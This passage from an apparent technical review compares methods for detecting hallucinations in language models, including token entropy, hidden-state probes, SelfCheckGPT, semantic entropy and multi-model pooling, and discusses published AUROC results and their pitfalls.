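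Average entropy separated hallucinated answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 57% to 78% for Llama-3-8B and 60% to 75% for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the questions. The average has an obvious weakness, because a doubtful year can disappear among seven easy words. If the year has an entropy of 2.0 and each of the other words 0.1, the average is only 0.34. Villani and colleagues therefore combine the average with the highest value:

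calibrated entropy score = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

F(*x*) is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers whose entropy is at most *x*. If an answer's average token entropy exceeds that of 60% of those tokens and its highest exceeds that of 99%, the score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77. The score improved AUROC by only about half a point for each of these two models, averaged over the eight question sets. It still did about as well as some methods that generate several answers and compare their meanings, such as semantic entropy, with a fraction of the computation.

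*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses only the first token of the answer after any introductory words, and rescales that token's entropy so that 1 means complete confidence. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies both the average and the maximum to models that take images as well as text, the successors of the 2021 captioning systems. These scores require token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

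The type of question can also distort uncertainty scores. "Who won the championship in 2024?", an example from *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), doesn't specify the sport. A model ought to be uncertain here, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often pick one reading and answer with apparent confidence. Uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model got wrong. Questions with several right answers raised the scores, because the model divided its probability among those answers, which made correct answers look uncertain.

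### Reading the hidden states

Before a model produces its final probabilities, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Hidden states may contain information that the probabilities don't show. A *linear probe* computes a score from a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag hallucinated names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They also tried adding small trainable adapters to the network. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

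| Task | Entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (LongFact) | 71% | 87% | 90% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 65% | 87% | 91% |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 84% | 95% | 98% |

Entropy did much better on short answers than on long ones, perhaps because a trivia answer leaves less room for harmless choices of wording. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the linear probe on trivia, by 94% to 92%. On long answers, the probes did much better than entropy. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of sound items in LongFact, entropy caught 30% of the hallucinated ones, while the probe with adapters caught 72%.

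Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labeled it. It also labeled an item as hallucinated if it found too little information to decide, so the probes learned to detect missing support as well as falsehood. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia, the same labeling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probes can also miss a false relationship between real things, such as a claim that Moreau won the Keller Prize for a discovery someone else made.

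Obeso and colleagues found that a probe attached to one model worked almost as well on text written by another model, typically losing only two to four points of AUROC. On that text, the probe can't be detecting the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. It must partly be using its own model's knowledge of the subject, or recognising the kind of statement that is often wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model mid-answer on SimpleQA. Without a probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Reducing the errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, a loss the researchers consider too large for real use.

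### Confident errors

Xiao and Wang warned that a very confident model could still hallucinate. Later studies have looked for such errors directly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers into two groups. The answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an *associated* hallucination, because the model is drawing on a real connection between the man and the city. If the model guesses a birthplace for someone it has no information about, the hallucination is *unassociated*.

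They sorted the errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measuring how much the model's probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each group of errors from correct answers with LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
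|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 49% | 86% |
| Probes on internal states | 58% to 69% | 91% to 93% |

Token probability was no better than chance at detecting associated hallucinations. The sorting method partly causes this result, because blocking the name is likely to change a concentrated set of probabilities more than a spread-out one. But the errors are real and would go unnoticed in ordinary use.

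A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mixture of errors in the test. If every kind of error is compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the errors. About 16% of the errors in this dataset were associated, so token probability would have an overall AUROC of about 80%. If half were associated, it would be about 68%, even though the model and detector were the same. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, at 14% of all answers for the most popular group and 1% for the least popular. A test on obscure people could make a detector look better than it would be on the subjects that people usually ask about.

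A model can be confidently wrong about a question it can answer correctly, so not all confident errors come from missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Another version contains deliberate spelling mistakes and recommends guessing, so these figures don't show how common such errors are in ordinary conversations.

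Training a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. In one setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. A threshold chosen for one version would therefore work badly on the other.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had the knowledge by adjusting their internal states to favour correct answers. This removed up to 22% of errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly and less than 8% on questions they seemed not to know. The difference supports separating the two kinds of error, although most of both remained.

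### What geometric scores react to

Some detectors need no labelled examples, because they compute a fixed statistic from the model's internal states. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tests three of these. The *hidden score* measures the volume spanned by a text's hidden states, *matrix entropy* measures how evenly those states spread over different directions, and the *attention score* measures how much each token attends to itself rather than to earlier tokens.

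The researchers wrote answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, introduced one kind of fault at a time, and gave the answers to Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects mixed.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number | 57% | 56% | 60% |
| Answer to a different question | 94% | 81% | 96% |
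| Contradictory repetitions | 3% | 100% | 8% |
| Answer cut short | 83% | 39% | 83% |

All three statistics were poor at detecting false answers and much better at detecting some other faults. The values of 3% and 8% mean that the hidden and attention scores ranked almost every self-contradictory answer as sounder than the correct ones. A high result on a dataset with many irrelevant or unfinished answers would be weak evidence that a statistic detects false answers.

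On multiplication alone, the hidden score and matrix entropy detected false answers with an AUROC of 92%. Detection got worse when subjects were mixed, because the typical value of each statistic varied more between subjects than between true and false answers. Yeats and colleagues largely solved this problem by comparing each answer with versions in which they changed the number by one, two or five. This raised AUROC on the mixed set to 96% for the hidden score and matrix entropy, even for the smallest errors. But the method requires knowing which part of the text to change and what would make a plausible alternative, which is easy for a number but harder for a biography.

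The results probably overstate performance somewhat, because the table uses whichever of the 32 layers worked best for each fault. The model also didn't write the answers itself, so its internal states may differ from those it has when it makes its own mistakes.

### Reading a high or low value

High entropy at a word is evidence that the model had several plausible ways to continue. This is a good reason to check the claim if the word is a name, date or number, because few alternatives would mean the same thing. At an adjective or the start of a sentence, high entropy may reflect only a choice of wording. An editor with time to check 10 of 40 claims could sensibly start with the most uncertain names and dates.

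Low entropy is evidence that the input or the model's training strongly favored one continuation. Entropy may be close to zero when a model copies Moreau's wrong prize date from the source. It may be just as low when a model, without any source, repeats an error that was common in its training data. The editor should therefore also check a random sample of the low-entropy claims to estimate how many errors they contain.

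Neither value is a probability of error. Converting either one into a probability requires labelled examples from the same model on the same kind of task, and the labels must again come from a reference outside the model.

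## Agreement among repeated answers

Many users of commercial models can't see token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model the same question twenty times and compare the answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect hallucinations, with the model's other answers as the reference.

Methods that compare repeated answers assume that the answers vary more when a model is making them up than when it learned the fact in training. Manakul and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". A model will almost always continue with "footballer", because Messi appears so often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are plausible, so the model may produce a different one each time.

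### From twenty samples to a score

1. The model writes its main answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and at 0 it has no effect.
2. The model answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1, which lets the wording and the content vary.
3. A checker compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. The average of these comparisons is the sentence's score. A score near 0 means that the samples agree with the sentence, and a score near 1 suggests a hallucination.

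The paper tests five checkers. The most accurate is a judge model that receives a sample and a sentence and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. For sentence *i* and *N* samples:

prompt score(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ *x*

Here *x* is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for any other reply. The next best checker is an entailment model:

entailment score(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ p(contradiction) / (p(contradiction) + p(entailment))

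This formula ignores the neutral class, which matters when a sample doesn't mention the fact. If the entailment model assigns 95% to neutral, 3% to contradiction and 2% to entailment, the formula gives 3/5, or 0.6, although the sample contains almost no evidence either way.

The other three checkers are simpler or more roundabout:

- The BERTScore version finds the most similar sentence in each sample and subtracts the average similarity from 1.
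- The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers as the main text.
- The n-gram version counts words or word sequences across the samples and the main answer. It works best when it scores a sentence by its rarest single word.

The following table applies the prompt score to claims about Ada Moreau. The first two rows are for different models, one that learned the correct prize date and one that learned the wrong date from a mistaken web page.

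| Claim | True? | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the Keller Prize in 1988 | Yes | 18 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Won the Keller Prize in 1989 | No | 18 of 20 | 0.10 |
| Studied in Vienna (a guess) | No | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |
| Taught in Oslo (known, but seldom mentioned) | Yes | 5 of 20 | 0.75 |

The method catches the guess about Vienna but can't distinguish the learned error from the correct date. It also makes the post in Oslo look doubtful, because a short biography includes only some of the facts the model can produce.

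### Testing on GPT-3's biographies

To test the detector, Manakul and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. They drew the subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences major inaccurate (wholly invented), 33.1% minor inaccurate (partly wrong but on topic) and 27.0% accurate.

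Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their kappa was 0.595 for the three classes and 0.748 when the two inaccurate classes were merged, so they agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error than on how bad the error was. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label.

The next table gives AUC-PR for three targets. The token-probability column shows the best of four scores computed from GPT-3's own probabilities, and the best one differs from row to row.

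| Target | Chance | Token probabilities | Entailment checker | Prompt checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-factual sentences (major or minor) | 72.96% | 87.51% | 92.50% | 93.42% |
| Factual sentences | 27.04% | 53.97% | 66.08% | 67.09% |
| Major errors outside wholly invented passages | 29.72% | 38.89% | 45.17% | 53.19% |

Random scores would get 72.96%, so the 93.42% is less impressive than it looks. The prompt checker closes about 76% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on non-factual sentences, 55% on factual ones and only 33% on major errors outside wholly invented passages. Token probabilities close 54%, 37% and 13%, so repeated sampling is clearly better on all three targets.

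The last row is probably the most relevant to an editor. In 32 of the 238 passages, every sentence was a major error, and these passages contain more than a third of all the major errors. Those errors are presumably the easiest to detect, since a model with no information about a person will generate a different biography each time. It is harder to detect a single invented sentence in an otherwise reasonable biography.

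Averaging the sentence scores gives a score for the whole passage. The prompt checker's passage scores correlated with the human scores at 0.783, compared with 0.578 for the best token-probability score. The wholly invented passages probably raise the correlation here too, because they all fall at one end of the scale.

The prompt checker is expensive because it needed 38,160 comparisons for this dataset, which Manakul and colleagues estimated would cost about $20 with ChatGPT as the judge and $200 with GPT-3. But most of the benefit came from the first few samples, since four samples gave a correlation of 0.765 with ChatGPT and 0.731 with GPT-3. The two models gave different answers on 18% of the comparisons.

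### What a Wikipedia paragraph adds

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The prompt checker then measured support from an outside source instead of consistency.

| Measure | 20 samples | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-PR, non-factual sentences | 93.42% | 93.59% |
| AUC-PR, factual sentences | 67.09% | 73.11% |
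| AUC-PR, major errors outside wholly invented passages | 53.19% | 65.26% |
| Correlation with human passage scores | 0.783 | 0.859 |

The gain of 12 points on major errors suggests that outside evidence is useful, even though the first row hardly changes. One possible reason is that a model that knows something about a person repeats more of its errors across answers, though the paper doesn't test this. The reference paragraph also omits most of the full article, so a better source might widen the gap.

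Manakul and colleagues reply that no database covers every use of a language model. That is a good reason to use samples for a subject with no reliable source. For a person with a Wikipedia page, checking the page makes more sense and takes one comparison per sentence instead of 20.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing short answers raises a different problem, because a model can give the same answer in many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers before measuring how much they vary:

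1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. An entailment check compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. The probability of a group, P(*c*), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. If the provider doesn't supply probabilities, the share of answers in the group will do.
4. Semantic entropy = −Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*)

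This is the formula for the entropy of a single token, applied to meanings. Suppose the question is when Moreau won the Keller Prize, and each group's probability is its share of the answers:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All give 1988, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Nine give 1988 and one gives 1989 | 0.33 |
| Five give 1988, three 1989 and two 1990 | 1.03 |
| All give 1989 | 0 |

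If each wording in the first row counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be 2.30, and the model would look very uncertain even though every answer gives the same correct date. The last row shows that entropy has the same flaw as SelfCheckGPT, since ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0.

Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Farquhar said in a 2024 University of Oxford press release that the method "won't catch" consistent mistakes.

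The researchers tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 79.0%. Entropy without grouping reached 69.1%, and a method that asks the model whether its answer is true reached 69.8%. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent mistakes, so the 79.0% figure probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. It is still the right figure for a user who wants to detect wrong answers of any kind.

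Grouping can also go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Agreement is harder to measure in long texts, because a model asked to regenerate one sentence of a biography may write about the person's family instead of their career, which would look like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had a model write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, answered every question three times. Each claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, of which 45 were false, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.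 But it required 18 new answers per claim, and 45 false claims are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

### Scoring single facts

SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores can't show which part of a sentence is doubtful. *FactSelfCheck*, by Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), divides the text further, into three-part facts such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). These resemble atomic facts, but their fixed structure makes them easier to match across samples.

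The simplest version extracts such facts from every sample and counts matches:

fact score = 1 − (samples that contain the fact / all samples)

In another version, a judge model checks whether each sample's text supports the fact. In both versions, a sentence can take the highest score among its facts, on the view that one hallucinated fact makes the sentence wrong.

Sawczyn and colleagues used the SelfCheckGPT data and a new dataset, FavaMultiSamples, which covers a wider range of subjects. They ran SelfCheckGPT with a newer judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives AUC-PR for detecting hallucinations.

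| Test | Random scores | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | FactSelfCheck, judge reads samples | FactSelfCheck, counting matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, SelfCheckGPT data | 72.96% | 93.60% | 92.45% | 88.48% |
| Facts, SelfCheckGPT data | 65.79% | 86.18% | 93.41% | 87.99% |
| Sentences, FavaMultiSamples | 21.70% | 46.91% | 42.80% | 48.52% |

Scoring individual facts instead of sentences did not improve results on GPT-3's sentences, but it clearly improved them on individual facts. The fact-level comparison favours FactSelfCheck, as the paper acknowledges, because SelfCheckGPT had to give each fact the average score of the sentences that contain it. Also, GPT-4o, not people, labelled the 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia.

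In the last row, SelfCheckGPT scores about a third of the way from chance to perfect, compared with three quarters of the way on the GPT-3 biographies. The best version of FactSelfCheck also differs between the two datasets, so someone with new, unlabelled text can't know which version to use.

A more precise warning may still help a model correct itself. When GPT-4o revised the GPT-3 passages with no help, 23% of the sentences were factual afterwards, compared with 25% when it had a list of suspect sentences and 31% when it had a list of suspect facts. The paper describes the rise from 23% to 31% as a 35.5% increase, which is correct in relative terms, but the absolute rise is about eight percentage points. Even with the list of suspect facts, 64% of the revised sentences were non-factual. GPT-4o had no source to consult, so a warning that a date was doubtful didn't give it the correct date.

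### Errors that a model repeats

All these methods miss errors that a model makes every time, so their value depends on how common such errors are. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error *self-consistent* if a model gives the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

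The researchers then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 36% to 54% | 82% to 92% |
| Average token probability | 46% to 63% | 65% to 86% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 53% to 75% | 67% to 85% |
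| Probe on hidden states, trained on the other question set | 69% to 79% | 86% to 92% |

Semantic entropy was certain to perform poorly on self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected them for their lack of variation. Its accuracy can even fall below 50%, since some correct answers vary a little and are therefore rated more likely to be wrong than the errors. The results for the other signals are more informative. Probes never compare samples, yet they also lost accuracy, so these errors resemble correct answers in the model's internal states as well as in its output.

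The number of errors counted as repeated depends on the definition. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which produces less variation than the temperature of 1 used in SelfCheckGPT, but they required all 16 answers to match. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) used only three samples and counted an error as repeated if at least two gave the same wrong answer and none gave the right one. For example, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" three times, although he is a footballer.

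By this looser rule, repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. Disagreement between samples detected them with an AUROC of 34% to 55%, compared with 80% to 96% for varying errors. The researchers point out that this gap is partly circular, because agreement both defines the groups and serves as the detector. They therefore kept the same groups but measured how much the full responses varied in wording and in meaning. The gap shrank to 8 to 29 points but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. These measures still depend on variation between samples, so the test removes only part of the circularity.

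A stricter test was possible for two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, because they are diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A detector that used only the steps behind one answer found repeated errors with an AUROC of 60% to 79%. It still did better on varying errors, though for Dream the difference was statistically significant on only one of the three question sets.

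As with token probabilities, the overall AUROC depends on the mixture of errors. The first three columns of figures below are the paper's results for trivia questions, and the last is their weighted average.

| Model | Repeated errors, share of hallucinations | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9% | 51.5% | 94.8% | 61.5% |

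Disagreement detects both kinds of error at least as well in Qwen as in Dream, but its overall AUROC is 15 points lower for Qwen because most of Qwen's errors are repeated. The overall AUROC for one model is therefore a poor predictor of how well the same detector will work on another.

Whether a model repeats an error depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse was true on only 17. Both models repeated errors on 67.

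### Asking a second model

If different models repeat different errors, comparing their answers should reveal some errors that repeated answers from one model would not. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Suppose one model gives 1989 for Moreau's prize in all ten of its answers, and another gives 1988 in all ten. Each model has a semantic entropy of 0, but the 20 answers together have an entropy of 0.69, which signals a problem but doesn't show which model is right.

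In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of pooling with teams drawn from 15 open models. Each team generated about 40 answers per question in total, chose the most common one and treated high entropy across the answers as a warning of possible hallucination. The study compared each team with its members working alone, each generating as many answers as the whole team. Among 586 teams of strong models with similar ability, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member.

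The average gain was 1.8% over the best member, 5.6% over the median member and 18.8% over the worst. Pooling is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model suits the task. Each AUROC measures how well a system detects errors in its own final answers, and the team's answers differ from those of its members, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice tests, which make answers easy to match, so the results may not apply to biographies.

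Teams of stronger models beat their best member more reliably. Till and colleagues suggest that capable models make mistakes that are less random, which leaves more repeated errors for the other models to expose. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the trend that Tan and colleagues found with model size.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that existing methods based on a single model's samples are already close to the best that such samples allow. It improves on them by adding a second model as a verifier:

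score = (1 − λ) × disagreement with the model's own samples + λ × disagreement with the verifier's samples

The weight λ sets how much the verifier affects the score. If a model always gives 1989 and the verifier always gives 1988, the first term is 0 and the second is high, so the score rises with λ.

Tan and colleagues instead feed the first model's answer to the second model and score it with a probe on the second model's hidden states, so the second model doesn't have to generate any text. With probes trained on the other question set, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 69–79% to 79–88%. Some of the gain may come from using a better model rather than from combining two. When Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions, its own probe scored 82.5%, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 87.4%, and the two together scored 87.9%. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best combination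 gave the smaller model's probe no weight.

A team of models, like an ensemble, can't reveal an error that all its members have learned. The 9.6% overlap is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models and may be higher for widespread misconceptions. Models can also pass errors to each other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) objects that consistency methods treat answers as independent, which fails when models interact. If one model has read another's answer before giving its own, they may agree only because it copied. Evaluators who use agreement as evidence should therefore collect each model's answers before the models see one another's.

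## Testing the metrics against human judgement

The people who propose a metric usually test it themselves, on one or two datasets. Kulkarni and colleagues instead ran many existing metrics on the same data, to see whether they agreed with the labels and with one another. They divide the metrics into six groups:

- Word overlap: ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU and Knowledge F1.
- Similarity of meaning: BERTScore, and a version called Knowledge BERTScore that compares the reply with the reference passage.
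- UniEval, a trained evaluator with separate scores for consistency and groundedness.
- Q², the question-answering metric of Honovich and colleagues.
- Classifiers: Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue, and a judge model. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its appendix names the smaller gpt-4o-mini.
- An ensemble, which combines five of the other scores.

The judge counts a reply as hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or adds to it. That rule suits a test of faithfulness, but the researchers used much the same one for TruthfulQA, where it penalises a correct answer for including a true detail that isn't in the reference answers.

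### Agreement with the labels

Two of the four datasets came with labels. Begin contains replies by four older models, including GPT-2, to conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU_DoG and TopicalChat. People had labelled each reply as faithful, unfaithful or generic, and Kulkarni and colleagues dropped the generic ones. HaluEval pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT was told to write, so its labels are based on how each answer was produced. Kulkarni and colleagues describe both sets of labels as human annotations.

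The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound replies, weighting each score by the number of replies of that kind. The base rates and the scores for a metric that flags every reply can be calculated from the published results.

| Data | Base rate | Flag everything | Judge | Ensemble | Critic | Knowledge BERTScore | Q² | UniEval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
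| Begin, CMU_DoG | 83% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 82% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 61% | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50% | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| HaluEval, questions | 50% | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

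The judge did best on average and was the only metric with a reasonable score on all five sets. But on TopicalChat it did worse than a metric that flags every reply. It flagged 1,993 of the 3,805 replies there, although about 3,100 were hallucinated, so it missed at least 1,100.

Several other scores match the "flag everything" column because those metrics flagged everything or almost everything. UniEval's consistency score flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 CMU_DoG replies. Kulkarni and colleagues noticed this and call the apparent success a mirage. Critic did well on Wizard of Wikipedia, which resembles its training data, but did no better than random guessing on HaluEval.

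Q²'s weighted F1 of 0.40 on CMU_DoG is puzzling, because the researchers say they chose thresholds to maximise weighted F1, and a threshold that flagged every reply would have given 0.75. The paper's main table reports weighted F1 for the judge and Critic but AUC-PR for the other metrics, so its averages don't rank the metrics fairly. The paper also gives 0.50 as the chance level for AUC-PR, which is right for HaluEval but not for data in which 83% of replies are hallucinated.

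The metrics mostly correlated weakly with one another, and on Begin the correlation between UniEval's consistency score and the judge was negative. The weak correlations between metrics suggest that at least some of them are often wrong, since two metrics that each classify 90% of replies correctly must agree on at least 80%. High agreement can also be misleading. UniEval and Knowledge BERTScore were right about largely the same replies on CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, but only because both flagged nearly every reply.

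### Model size and decoding

Thirty-seven models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters generated new answers for TruthfulQA and for FaithDial, which is a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers compared five ways of choosing words. Greedy decoding and beam search favour the most probable text, while the other three methods sample at random from the model's probabilities.

Most metrics gave better scores to greedy decoding and beam search, though BERTScore and Knowledge BERTScore did not on FaithDial. Most also gave better scores to models trained to follow instructions. Larger models did not consistently score better, and the metrics sometimes gave opposite results. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their Knowledge BERTScore but improved their scores from Critic and the judge.

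In Kulkarni and colleagues' significance tests, the scores from the judge, ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU, UniEval's groundedness score and Q² all differed significantly with model size on both datasets, although they write that only the judge's did. More importantly, nobody labelled these new answers, so if a metric stays flat as models grow, the experiment can't show whether the metric is poor or the larger models really hallucinate as much as the smaller ones.

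### What surface text gives away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined whether detectors that read a model's internal states score well for the wrong reason. In four of their six datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. As a control, they built a baseline that compares the words of the answers, giving more weight to rare words, without using the model.

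The DRIFT paper tested 22 methods, including its own, on Llama-3.3-70B. DRIFT and SAPLMA are probes trained on labelled hidden states. The activation-variance method is also a trained probe, but it measures how much the hidden states vary over ten answers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 98% | 69% | 77% | not available |
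| DRIFT | 96% | 73% | 91% | 47% |
| SAPLMA | 54% | 75% | 91% | 46% |
| Activation variance | 69% | 27% | 82% | 78% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 43% | 56% | 54% | 54% |

The best evidence for this argument is a second run on HaluEval, in which Llama wrote its own answers instead of reading prepared ones. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 96% to 62%, so a developer who had trusted the first figure would have greatly overestimated how well DRIFT performs on Llama's own answers.

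The baseline is harder to interpret because its published formula gives only one number per pair, the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. That number can't identify which answer is hallucinated, so the code presumably compares each answer with the reference. If so, the baseline uses the correct answer, which the detectors don't have, and its 98% doesn't prove that DRIFT relied on wording.

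The text is also inconsistent with the results table. According to the text, every method scores between 43% and 57% on RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents, but in the table one method scores 39% and the activation-variance method scores 78%. The baseline is at chance on HaluBench according to the text, but at 77% in the table. If the table is right, HaluBench also has surface clues, and the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is too strong.

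### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed another source of confusion by giving 16 detectors the same answers to score. Four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the answers on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to computer code. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the references and labelled it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

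The next table gives AUROCs for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the tokens. MIND and PRISM, like SAPLMA, use hidden states.

| Detector | Questions (eight datasets) | Answers from documents (RAGTruth) | Summaries (XSum) | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 74% | 71% | 64% | 55% | 66% |
| Perplexity | 76% | 71% | 64% | 64% | 83% |
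| Semantic entropy | 63% | 51% | 52% | 67% | 60% |
| MIND | 78% | 65% | 62% | 64% | 92% |
| SAPLMA | 81% | 78% | 67% | 71% | 93% |
| PRISM | 82% | 80% | 68% | 68% | 87% |

Every detector in the table did much worse on some tasks than on others. Access to the model's internals made little difference to average performance. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 66.1% for detectors that see only text, 66.5% for those that use probabilities and 65.9% for those that read internal states. Detectors in the last group ranged from 56.7% to 75.5%, so the choice of method mattered far more than the type of access.

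SAPLMA and PRISM have an advantage here because they train on 60% of each dataset with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which also labels the test data. Part of their lead may come from learning GPT-4o-mini's labelling patterns. MIND trains without those labels and still did well on questions and tool use.

SAPLMA scored 70% to 78% on RAGTruth across the four models tested by Li and colleagues, but only 46% in the tests by Hussain and Kantarcioglu. Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers and used a judge's labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's existing answers with labels by human experts, so Llama-3.3-70B was presumably reading text that other models had written. I would not treat either figure as the detector's general accuracy on document-based answers.

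Semantic entropy shows a similar gap. It averaged 59% to 66% on questions in *OpenHalDet*, compared with 79.0% in the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues. *OpenHalDet* used five samples instead of ten, newer models and a different mix of questions, including multiple choice, and any of these differences could have lowered the score.

### Origin, categories and marked spans

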